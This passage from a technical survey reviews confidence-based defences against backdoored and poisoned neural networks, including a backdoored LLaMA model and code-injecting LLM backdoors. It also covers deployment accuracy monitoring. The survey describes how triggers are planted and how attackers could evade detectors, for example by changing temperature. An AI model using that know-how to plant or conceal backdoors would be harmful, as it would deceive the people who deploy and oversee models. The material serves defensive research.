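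Rescaling also makes trivial differences look large. Suppose four honest participants have scores of 2.60, 2.61, 2.62 and 2.63. After rescaling, these become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the server excludes the first two participants as malicious. Honest participants with difficult or unusual data would be the most likely to be excluded.

In two later defences, the server scores the models. In *FedGuard* (2025), the server runs every participant's model on public data and compares each model's confidence with that of a reference model. A separate classifier, trained on simulated attacks, then classifies each participant individually, so it can accept all of them. If it classifies all of them as malicious, the server keeps the model closest to the reference model. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server creates a synthetic data set and measures each model's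 loss on it. One version compares each loss with the median, since malicious models tend to have higher losses.

Server-side scoring removes the opportunity to report a false score, but a model that behaves normally on the server's data could still pass. Li and colleagues tested four attacks, none of which plants a backdoor. Their results support using a loss-based score against attacks that ruin accuracy, but leave their claim about all attacks largely untested.

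### Backdoors and distance from the decision boundary

Edraki and colleagues found that backdoors can shorten or lengthen the distance from clean images to the decision boundary, which they call the margin. They studied 3,460 image classifiers that they trained, about half of them backdoored, and a NIST collection. They measure this margin in changes to an image's pixels, and it differs from the margin between logits that determines MSP.

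There were three kinds of backdoor. Many-to-one backdoors send all triggered images to one class, and many-to-many backdoors send triggered images from each class to a different target. Mixed backdoors combine the two and leave some triggered images with their correct labels.

| Models trained on | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST collection | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
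| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Many-to-one backdoors reduced the average distance in all four collections, by 40% in the NIST models but only 3% in the CIFAR-10 models. Many-to-many backdoors increased it by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that triggered images can act as a regularizer, discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely.

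These averages don't show how well distance would identify a single backdoored model, because that also depends on how much the distance varies among clean models. The poisoning was also heavy, with triggers in 15% to 20% of the training images, and lighter poisoning might have a smaller effect.

A shorter distance also need not mean lower confidence. For a two-class linear model with logit gap w·x + b, the distance from an input to the boundary is

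$$d = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

so the logit gap is the distance multiplied by the length of w. If a clean model has a distance of 1 and a weight length of 3, the gap is 3 and the MSP is 0.953. A backdoored model with a distance of only 0.8 but a weight length of 4 has a gap of 3.2 and an MSP of 0.961. The backdoored model is closer to its boundary and yet more confident.

Edraki and colleagues' detector relies mainly on the direction in which the decision boundary lies. They found that in backdoored models, a single change to the pixels often pushes many different images across the boundary. The detector finds such a change using a small batch of clean images, applies it to the other clean images, and flags the model if at least half the predictions become wrong. It correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 85.3% of the FashionMNIST models, but only 61.1% of the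 NIST models trained to resist adversarial examples.

### Confidence and accuracy as poisoning increases

In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) come closest to measuring confidence directly. They planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets, a standard attack that stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to a target class. As they raised the share of poisoned images, average confidence on clean images of that class stayed relatively stable, and it was 0.92 when the trigger worked 85% of the time. They report similar results for four other attacks.

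The label-conflict argument predicts this for a trigger that the network can recognize. But the result covers only training images in the target class, and networks tend to be more confident on training images. "Relatively stable" is also too imprecise for the reference-model test, which could flag a fall in confidence of 0.01, barely visible on a graph from 0 to 1.

Accuracy on clean images did change. The table shows results for BadNets at several poisoning rates. The same network trained on clean data had 85.9% accuracy.

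| Training images poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images sent to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.3% | 98.2% |
| 30% | 83.4% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| 3% | 85.1% | 96.3% |
| 0.1% | 85.4% | 77.7% |
| 0.05% | 85.7% | 57.4% |

An attacker has little reason to poison more than 3% of the images. Going from 3% to 50% makes the trigger only two points more reliable and lowers accuracy by almost five points, which a buyer might notice. Poisoning 3% lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. That drop would stand out against the variation Jordan measured between clean training runs when training was long, but not when it was short.

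Other attacks reduced accuracy on clean data more noticeably. Wang and colleagues report that SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images without changing their labels, lowered accuracy on a 16-class subset of ImageNet from 84% to 77%. TrojanNN lowered accuracy on photographs of public figures from 83.9% to 79.8%. Average confidence may well have fallen in these models too, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

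A backdoor can coincide with a small gain in accuracy. *Can You Hear It?* (2021) tests backdoors in audio classifiers, using triggers too high-pitched for people to hear. The backdoored convolutional networks were slightly more accurate on clean recordings than networks without a backdoor when there were ten classes, but less accurate with the full data set. The pattern was reversed for LSTMs, which process a recording step by step. The paper gives the same explanation for the gains as Edraki and colleagues, that poisoned examples can act as a regularizer.

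### A comparison that nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to compare average MSP on clean data between large groups of clean and backdoored models. Such a study would need little computing, since collections with thousands of both kinds already exist. A researcher could average each model's MSP over the same clean images, then compute the AUROC for separating backdoored models from clean ones with the same architecture and training recipe.

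The result would depend on the size of the fall in confidence relative to the variation between models. If the averages of both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, and backdoors lower the mean by Δ, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table uses the invented spread of 0.004.

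| Fall in average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 64% |
| 0.004 | 76% |
| 0.008 | 92% |

If BadNets at a 3% poisoning rate lowered average confidence by as much as it lowered accuracy, confidence would fall by 0.008, and the test would work well at this spread. If confidence fell by only a quarter as much, the test would be weak. The published evidence does not show which is closer to the truth. For attacks that increase average confidence, the AUROC would be below 50%.

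A convincing study would also need to report results for several poisoning rates, because averaging over heavily poisoned models could overstate how well the test works against a careful attacker.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that tested accuracy on clean data, a measure closely related to average confidence. The organizers scored one part of the contest with three detectors. The simplest used a network's clean accuracy. Another used specificity, which concerns whether a network behaves normally when given patterns other than its own trigger. The third, MNTD, learns which inputs to give a network and how to recognize a backdoor from the outputs.

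On digit classifiers with standard backdoors, the best of the three had an AUROC of 94.1%. Contestants then built working backdoored networks on which the best AUROC was between 49.3% and 54.2%, about chance.

The last result slightly exaggerates how well these networks were hidden, because contestants could improve their score by pushing the AUROC of the accuracy and specificity detectors below 50%. A defender who noticed this could reverse those detectors' scores and do better than chance. Even allowing for this, Mazeika and colleagues found the winning networks harder to detect than the organizers' own hard-to-detect examples, for which the best AUROC was 73.9%.

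An AUROC below 50% for the accuracy detector would mean backdoored networks tended to be more accurate on clean data than clean networks. A defender who flags only unusually low accuracy would then do worse than one who guessed. The same could happen to a defender who flags low average confidence, because an attacker can raise confidence by changing the temperature.

In the final round, contestants had to detect backdoors made with one of the winning methods. Three established detectors had AUROCs of 49.0% to 60.3%, but the top two teams reached 100%. One of those teams trained a classifier directly on the networks' weights. In the main detection contest, which covered four image data sets, the winning team reached 99.98%, partly by feeding simple statistics of each layer's weights to a classifier.

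A network can look normal on clean inputs and still carry clear traces of a backdoor in its weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports strong results on many benchmarks from a simple classifier trained on weights. Before training it, the researchers subtract the weights of a reference model and align the networks with one another. But a near-perfect score in a contest does not guarantee that such detectors will recognize backdoors made in another way.

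### Backdoor detection after TrojAI

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that ended with a final report in January 2026, settled on two methods for detecting backdoors in trained models, neither of which uses average confidence. One of them, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. Reese and colleagues report that it is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. In very large models, the traces of a backdoor can be too faint to detect.

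The other method, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that activates the suspected backdoor. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as models grew. It can produce false alarms by finding a pattern that exploits an accidental weakness in a clean model.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains were less consistent on held-out data. Many detectors overfit to the models in one round of testing. They generalized fairly well to new architectures and data sets but were very sensitive to learning rates, training length and the tested model's accuracy. These factors also affect average confidence, so more advanced detectors and confidence tests both need suitable reference models.

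The programme began testing language models only in its later years. Reese and colleagues describe the security of these models as an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. They had some success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes often detected backdoor behaviour best in the early to middle layers, but their performance depended strongly on how the backdoor had been introduced during training.

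## When unusually high confidence is the warning sign

Many backdoors raise a model's confidence. A trigger is an easy pattern to learn and always comes with the same label, so a network often gives the target class a very high probability when the trigger is present. A monitor that flags only low MSPs accepts such an input. If the threshold is 0.62, a triggered photograph with an MSP of 0.99 passes and looks safer than most ordinary ones.

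### Why a trigger raises confidence

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the effect to triggers varying less than natural features. Photographs of birds show many species from many angles, but a typical trigger looks the same in every poisoned image. The network overfits to this repeated pattern, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

They illustrate this with a linear model, in which the logit of class c is w_c·x. The margin of an example is the logit of its labelled class minus the highest other logit. Suppose every training example has a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image x from class s, and a poisoned copy with the trigger v added and the label t. Then

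$$w_s\cdot x - w_t\cdot x \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_t\cdot(x+v) - w_s\cdot(x+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$w_t\cdot v - w_s\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the original class's lead and then give the target class a lead of its own. If τ is 3, the trigger shifts the gap between the two logits by at least 6.

A poisoned image needs a logit margin of only 3, like any clean image, so its MSP may not stand out. The trigger produces a larger margin on inputs that don't already favor class s. For example, a clean image of the target class already leads class s by at least 3, and adding the trigger raises that lead to at least 9. With only two classes, an increase from 3 to 9 raises the MSP from 0.953 to 0.9999.

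In *Confidence Matters*, Wang and colleagues measured backdoored networks' confidence on clean images and on poisoned training images. With a BadNets trigger that worked 85% of the time, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 0.92 on clean images of the target class. When they raised the poisoning rate until the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, most poisoned images scored well above the clean ones. The same was true of four other attacks.

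A gap of 0.03 between averages is too small for a simple upper limit on MSP to work. If 30% of clean images score above 0.99, flagging everything above 0.99 gives a 30% false alarm rate on clean images. More useful tests disturb the input or the network and check whether the confidence stays high.

### Blending an input with other images

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) disturb the input. In one example, a backdoor makes a digit classifier predict 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. When a defender blends a clean 8 with other digits, the prediction changes from blend to blend, but it stays at 7 if the 8 carries the square.

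The test has four steps:

1. Blend the input with each of N randomly chosen clean images. Gao and colleagues mostly use 100.
2. Run the classifier on every blend and compute the entropy of its class probabilities.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

In symbols, with x_n as the nth blend,

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_k(x_n)\log_2 p_k(x_n)$$

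Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the clean scores and set the threshold at the percentile that matches the acceptable false-alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The first percentile is therefore 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, close to the 0.28 they report. At this threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. The highest score of any triggered image was below 0.00000001, while the lowest clean score was 0.029.

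Detection was harder on the digits. Clean digits had a mean score of only 0.196, and STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the fitted threshold was negative, so it could not flag anything, because entropy is never below zero. A defender can avoid this problem by ranking each input's score among the scores of clean inputs, as Bates and colleagues do.

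The score averages the model's uncertainty on each blend. Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted class changes from one blend to the next. If the model confidently classified an 8 as a 3 in one blend and as a 5 in the next, the 8 would score near zero. This may be one reason why clean digits scored so low.

STRIP also relies on the trigger working on any image. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked 98% of the time on seven chosen classes but at most 20% on ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender has some triggered images for comparison.

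### Amplifying the network

Blending can also destroy a faint trigger. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by changing the network instead of the image. Most image networks contain batch normalization layers, which standardize the features, multiply them by a learned number γ and add another learned number β. *IBD-PSC* multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last few of these layers.

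In a backdoored network, this lowers the probability that clean images get for their original predicted class, but hardly affects triggered images. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, sufficiently large features push every input into the attacker's target class. A triggered image is already there, so its prediction survives. The detector works as follows:

1. Amplify one layer, then two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean sample. Call this number of layers k.
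2. Make five amplified networks, with k, k + 1, and up to k + 4 amplified layers.
3. Find the class y′ that the original network predicts for the input, and average the probabilities that the five networks give to it.
4. Flag the input if the average exceeds 0.9.

$$\mathrm{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4} p^{(i)}_{y'}(x)$$

Amplifying several layers can change a prediction because the later layers still standardize their inputs with averages recorded before the amplification. Multiplying only the logits by 1.5 would never change a prediction, since it is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

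The table shows AUROCs, in percent, for detecting triggered CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| Blend | Faint pattern over the image | 45.3 | 99.8 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 46.9 | 98.4 |
| ISSBA | Nearly invisible pattern, different for each image | 36.4 | 100.0 |
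| BATT | Spatial transformation | 44.9 | 99.9 |

STRIP treats low entropy as the sign of a trigger, but its AUROC is below 50%, or worse than chance, for four of these attacks, so blended triggered images tended to have *higher* entropy than blended clean ones.

IBD-PSC can mistake clean images of the target class for triggered ones, because the amplified network already favours that class. Under the WaNet attack, it flagged 69% of clean target-class images, compared with 8% of clean images from other classes. It flagged 18% of clean target-class images under Blend and 0.2% under BadNets. A defender who checks only the overall false-alarm rate could miss this problem, especially when there are many classes.

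Hou and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who knew about it and trained the network to classify clean images correctly after amplification. The AUROC stayed above 93% in all but one setting, a WaNet attack, where it fell to 82%. The method requires full access to the network, whereas STRIP requires only the network's output probabilities.

### Finding poisoned training images

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The researchers first measured how much the top probability varied between runs with dropout. It varied less for images poisoned with BadNets than for clean images, but for images poisoned with WaNet it sometimes varied as much or more.

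A different effect of dropout proved more reliable. At a suitable dropout rate, most clean CIFAR-10 images changed their predicted class, almost always to the attacker's target class, while poisoned images kept theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that dropout removes the details that identify a clean image, so the network falls back on the class with the strongest learned associations. They call the change of class a prediction shift, and they measure the confidence lost:

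$$\mathrm{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

Here c is the class predicted without dropout, P_c is its probability, and the sum covers three runs with dropout. A low score suggests that the image may be poisoned. If dropout lowers P_c for a clean image from 0.98 to an average of 0.20, the score is 0.78. If it lowers P_c for a poisoned image only from 0.99 to an average of 0.97, the score is 0.02.

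Li and colleagues choose a dropout rate that changes about 80% of predictions on held-out clean images and makes the training set differ most from those images. They flag every training image that scores below the 25th percentile of the held-out images. Averaged over seven attacks, this method found 99% of poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 96% in a set of traffic signs and 93% in Tiny ImageNet. Average false-alarm rates were between 12% and 19%.

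Those rates matter a lot when poisoning is rare. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 images in a data set carry a WaNet trigger. At the published CIFAR-10 rates, the method would find all 5,000 and also flag about 5,200 clean images. In the test of Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to evade detection, only 1% of the images were poisoned. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the method would find 491 and also flag about 9,100 clean ones, so only 5% of the flags would be correct. A defender could still delete every flagged image and retrain, but the flags alone would be poor evidence that anyone had poisoned the data.

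Li and colleagues ran STRIP on the same training images. It found only 5% of the WaNet images at a 10% false-alarm rate, which is worse than chance and consistent with Hou and colleagues' results. It found 99% of the Blend images at a 12% false-alarm rate, but Hou and colleagues measured a below-chance AUROC for that attack. Hou and colleagues tested new images rather than training images, and the two teams' training procedures also differed. STRIP's performance against the same attack can therefore vary greatly between settings.

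DTInspector, the detector from *Confidence Matters*, uses the training data to check the whole model. For each class, it takes the 50 training images that the network assigns to that class most confidently and the 50 it assigns least confidently. It learns a small patch that changes the network's predictions on nearly all the high-confidence images. Then it adds the same patch to the low-confidence images and counts how many predictions change.

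For an ordinary class, the patch has to disrupt natural features, so it usually changes predictions for both confident and unconfident images. For the target class, many of the confident images are poisoned, and the easiest way to change their predictions is to cover the trigger. That patch does little to the unconfident images, which have no trigger to cover. DTInspector flags the model if the share of changed predictions is unusually low for one class compared with the others.

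Wang and colleagues report correct results for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and data set. On CIFAR-10, DTInspector detected triggers that covered almost half of the image. It missed the backdoor when they poisoned 0.06% of the training images, but at that rate the trigger worked only 66% of the time. At 0.07%, the trigger worked 72% of the time and DTInspector detected it. They also compared the features of confident and unconfident images directly, without a patch, but this produced false alarms on clean networks. High confidence helped them choose which images to examine, but was not enough to identify a backdoor.

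### The largest margin for each class

Someone who downloads a model usually has no access to its training data. MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, needs only the network itself and no clean images. It searches for the input that gives each class the largest possible margin:

$$r_c = \max_x\Bigl[z_c(x) - \max_{k\ne c} z_k(x)\Bigr]$$

The search starts from 30 images of random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the margin. The resulting images need not look like any recognizable object. If one class reaches a far larger margin than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

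To decide how large is too large, the detector sets aside the largest of the K margins, r_max, and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the rest. It then computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where H₀(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below r. The detector flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, r_max has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution. With 100 classes, it has to exceed 99.95%, since the largest of many values is naturally more extreme.

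MSP would not work in this test because the search pushes it almost to 1 for every class. Margins of 20 and 60, for example, both give an MSP within a millionth of 1. Using margins also prevents an outlier class from being hidden by a change of temperature, which multiplies the margins of all classes by the same number.

In ten attack settings on CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected between 77% and 100% of the backdoored networks and identified the target class. It also flagged 4 of 30 clean networks (13%), above the intended 5%, though 30 networks are too few to measure the rate well. The fit may contribute to these false alarms because it leaves out the largest margin even when the network is clean.

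How well MM-BD detected an attack depended on how well the attack worked. With a clean-label attack, MM-BD detected 1 of 10 networks when the trigger worked 11% of the time, and all 10 when the trigger worked 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that severely unbalanced training classes can also produce an unusually large margin.

MM-BD did much worse in the Rayan AI Contest, where teams had to identify backdoored networks without knowing the attack. *No Trust Issues Here* reports an accuracy of about 60% for MM-BD. The paper's extension of the method reached 78% on the private test set and came second, one point behind the winner.

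The extension starts from real clean images, which the contest supplied, instead of random pixels. It then adjusts the activations of an early layer, instead of the image, to make the network as confident as possible in each class. It also replaces the gamma distribution with an exponential one and flags a model if p is below 0.08. The team chose the layer and the distribution after trying many alternatives, so these choices may not suit other kinds of network.

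An accuracy of 78% is too low to conclude that a flagged model has a backdoor. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 78% of clean networks and 78% of backdoored ones, and 5% of downloaded networks have backdoors. Only about 16% of the networks it flags would be backdoored.

### Raising confidence on unfamiliar images

MM-BD allows the search to change the pixels without limit. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, instead measure how far a small change can raise the MSP of an unfamiliar image. They noticed that adding a trigger to random noise made a backdoored network much more confident than a clean one. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so their detector, TRODO, searches for changes with a similar effect:

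1. Distort clean images so heavily that they no longer belong to the training distribution. If no clean training images are available, distort images from another data set.
2. Record the suspect network's MSP on each distorted image.
3. Adjust the pixels in ten steps to raise the MSP, while keeping the total change below a limit.
4. Compute the average rise.
5. Flag the network if the rise is unusually large compared with the rises in a clean reference network.

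$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\mathrm{MSP}(x_i^{*}) - \mathrm{MSP}(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here x_i is a distorted image and x_i* is the same image after the search. The limit in step 3 is the smallest change that raises the reference network's average MSP to 0.5. For example, if the average starts at 0.15 in both networks, it rises by 0.35 in the reference network. In a backdoored network, changes of the same size might raise it to 0.85, a rise of 0.70.

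Images that resemble the training data work best. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, TRODO's accuracy was 97% when it used photographs of similar objects and 83% when it used house numbers.

The table shows percent accuracy on the benchmark that Mirzaei and colleagues built and on two rounds of the TrojAI contests. Adversarial training means the attacker also trained the network to resist small changes to its inputs.

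| Networks tested | MM-BD | TRODO | TRODO without clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 79.3 | 90.7 | 79.4 |
| One target class, adversarial training | 62.1 | 87.3 | 77.0 |
| A target for each class | 48.7 | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| TrojAI, round 0 | 68.8 | 86.2 | – |
| TrojAI, round 11 | 51.3 | 61.3 | – |

MM-BD fails when each class has a target, as expected of a test that looks for a single outlier. TRODO instead compares the network with a clean one, so it doesn't need one class to stand out. However, it did only modestly better than guessing on the last TrojAI round.

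The comparison with other detectors warrants some caution because two established detectors scored below 25% when each class had a target. Half the networks in the authors' own benchmark are clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 50%. Scores so far below 50% suggest that the benchmark or its settings suited those two detectors badly.

TRODO measures MSP, so it also depends on the temperature. An attacker could raise the temperature to shrink every increase in MSP, unless the defender first fits both networks' temperatures on labelled clean data.

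### Backdoored language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 3-8B, an open-weight model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by adding "random" to the end of 50 reviews and including them in the training data with 500 clean ones. The trigger worked at least 95% of the time.

Ge and colleagues then used the tuned lens, which estimates what the model would predict from the activations at each layer. In the final layers, the highest token probability was significantly *higher* for clean reviews than for triggered ones. Predictions for triggered reviews also emerged in later layers than those for clean reviews. Logistic regression on the maximum probabilities from all layers separated clean from triggered cases with 98.8% accuracy.

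This is the reverse of what happened with poisoned images in *Confidence Matters*. One possible reason is that a triggered review still contains all its original words. A very negative review is strong evidence for "negative" while the trigger favours "positive", and 50 examples may not have been enough to train the model to ignore the conflict. The probabilities also cover the whole vocabulary, so confidence can fall when the model assigns some probability to other wordings of the same sentiment.

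A model also becomes unusually confident when a backdoor makes it produce a long fixed text. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that make a model write an exact string, such as a command that downloads and runs malicious code. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model sees the target string 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. It learns the string so well that it gives nearly every token in it a probability close to 1. The paper calls this pattern sequence lock.

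Normal text also contains many confident tokens, but it usually has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard looks for a long stretch without such a point:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. After each token, add one to the counter if the highest token probability exceeded 0.99. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. Stop the output and raise an alarm if the counter exceeds 10.

The test therefore needs 11 confident tokens in a row. Suppose half the tokens in normal answers exceed 0.99, independently of one another. A 50-token answer then has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. If 80% of the tokens exceed 0.99, the chance is about 61%. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows why a defender should set the run length using ordinary outputs from the same model. Boilerplate, familiar quotations and repetitive code could all produce long confident runs.

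Wang and colleagues report that ConfGuard caught nearly all the malicious outputs with very few false alarms in most of their experiments, which covered three models and five types of attack. A simpler detector, based on how predictable the whole answer was, did far worse. In one setting with a rare-word trigger, it flagged 99% of triggered inputs but also 97% of clean ones.

ConfGuard adds almost no delay and needs only the highest probability for each token, which some commercial providers supply. But it cannot detect a malicious answer shorter than 11 tokens, such as the one-word judgement in the film-review experiment. It could also miss a backdoor that causes a general behaviour, such as favouring a political candidate, if the wording varies each time.

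### When to use a two-sided test

A two-sided test flags scores that are unusually low or unusually high. It is the better choice when the defender does not know whether the corruption raises or lowers confidence, but it is less sensitive in each direction because the allowed false alarms are split between low and high scores.

Suppose the average clean confidence of healthy models follows a bell curve, and corruption moves it by two standard deviations. The table shows the share of corrupted models that each test catches at a 5% false-alarm rate.

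| Test | Corruption lowers confidence | Corruption raises confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flags low scores only | 64% | 0.01% |
| Flags low and high scores | 52% | 52% |

The two-sided test catches more corrupted models overall if more than about a fifth of them have raised confidence. A defender who worries mainly about randomly wrong labels can reasonably check only for low average confidence. Someone checking a model from an untrusted source should look for both high and low averages, since temperature changes and severe weight damage can raise the average, and some backdoors might too.

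For single inputs, the defender can rank each new score among n clean ones in both directions:

$$p = 2\min\!\left(\frac{1+\#\{\text{clean} \le x\}}{n+1},\ \frac{1+\#\{\text{clean} \ge x\}}{n+1}\right)$$

With 999 clean inputs and a false-alarm limit of 0.05, this test flags an input if at most 24 clean inputs score as low or lower, or at most 24 score as high or higher. The limit can also be split unevenly. If ordinary errors are the main concern, the defender might allow 4% false alarms for low scores and 1% for high ones.

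The upper half of this test fails if many clean inputs have an MSP that rounds to exactly 1. If 25 of the 999 do, no score can be high enough to trigger an alarm. The margin between the two largest logits avoids this problem because it keeps growing after the MSP has rounded to 1.

Even with precise scores, a two-sided test misses triggered inputs whose confidence lies within the normal range. To catch them, the defender needs a test that perturbs the input or the network, such as STRIP or IBD-PSC. STRIP may benefit from a two-sided threshold, since triggered images had unusually low entropy under BadNets but tended to have higher entropy than clean images under ISSBA. MM-BD and ConfGuard should remain one-sided, because an unusually small maximum margin or a short run of confident tokens is not a sign of the backdoors these methods are designed to detect.

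## Monitoring a model in use

A model that passes every check before release can still fail later. Its inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or the model itself may change through an update, tampering or a failing chip. Confidence scores can help with both problems. When inputs change, the defender uses the scores to estimate accuracy on live data (the inputs the model receives in use), which rarely has labels. To detect changes in the model, the defender repeatedly sends it the same inputs and checks whether the outputs have changed.

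### Estimating accuracy from the average

The simplest estimator, average confidence, takes the mean MSP on live data as the accuracy. This is exact if the model is perfectly calibrated on those inputs, but few models are. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, propose a correction called the difference of confidences (DoC). They measure how far average confidence has fallen since the clean data and subtract that fall from the clean accuracy:

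$$\text{estimated accuracy} = A_{\text{clean}} - (C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{live}})$$

Suppose a model has 93% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on clean data, and its mean confidence falls to 88% on live data. Average confidence estimates the accuracy on live data as 88%. DoC estimates it as 93 − (95 − 88) = 86%, because it subtracts the two points of overconfidence that the model showed on clean data.

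This simple form of DoC assumes that overconfidence stays at two points, but overconfidence can grow as inputs get harder. Guillory and colleagues therefore also fit a regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence, using labelled images that they distorted. If accuracy on the distorted images fell by 1.5 points for each point of confidence, the estimated accuracy in the example would be 93 − 1.5 × 7, or 82.5%.

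They tested these estimators on 12 kinds of ImageNet network. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers.

| Estimator | Natural shifts | New synthetic distortions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
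| DoC with regression | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

The simple form of DoC had an average error of 7.2 points on the natural shifts, which include sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. The regression made the estimates worse for two of the eight synthetic distortions, both kinds of blur, and for one network trained on heavily distorted images. On ImageNet-A, even a regression fitted on natural shifts was wrong by 29 points on average, so a defender should not rely on DoC when someone may have selected the inputs to cause errors.

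### Counting inputs above a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count inputs instead of averaging their scores. Their estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled clean data.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of clean inputs scoring above it equals that accuracy.
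3. Take the share of live inputs above the same threshold as the live accuracy.

If a model is 93% accurate on clean inputs, the threshold is the score that 7% of those inputs fall below, say 0.70. If 15% of live inputs score below 0.70, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 85%.

ATC does not require every input below the threshold to be an error. With all quantities as shares of the inputs,

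$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share above } t + \text{right answers below } t - \text{wrong answers above } t$$

The chosen threshold makes the last two terms cancel on clean data, and the estimate is exact on live data if they still cancel there. Garg and colleagues prove that they still cancel in a simple two-class problem, where the classifier uses one reliable feature and one that only tends to accompany the class, as a grassy background accompanies cows. ATC stays accurate when the link between the second feature and the class weakens or reverses. But it can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the live data.

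The next table gives the average errors that Garg and colleagues report, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on clean data. DoC is the simple form, without a regression.

| Live data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, synthetic distortions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
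| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Animals, new kinds within known classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

Average confidence and DoC gave similar results in most rows because temperature scaling had already removed most of the overconfidence on clean data. Without temperature scaling, the errors on the natural ImageNet shifts were 18.1 points for average confidence, 8.1 for DoC and 3.9 for ATC. For the satellite images, temperature scaling must have left a gap of at least eight points between confidence and accuracy on clean data, which DoC then removed.

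All three did badly on new kinds of animal, such as a breed of dog missing from the training data. A regression fitted on familiar kinds roughly halved DoC's error on the new ones, but ATC, which used no regression, still did better.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

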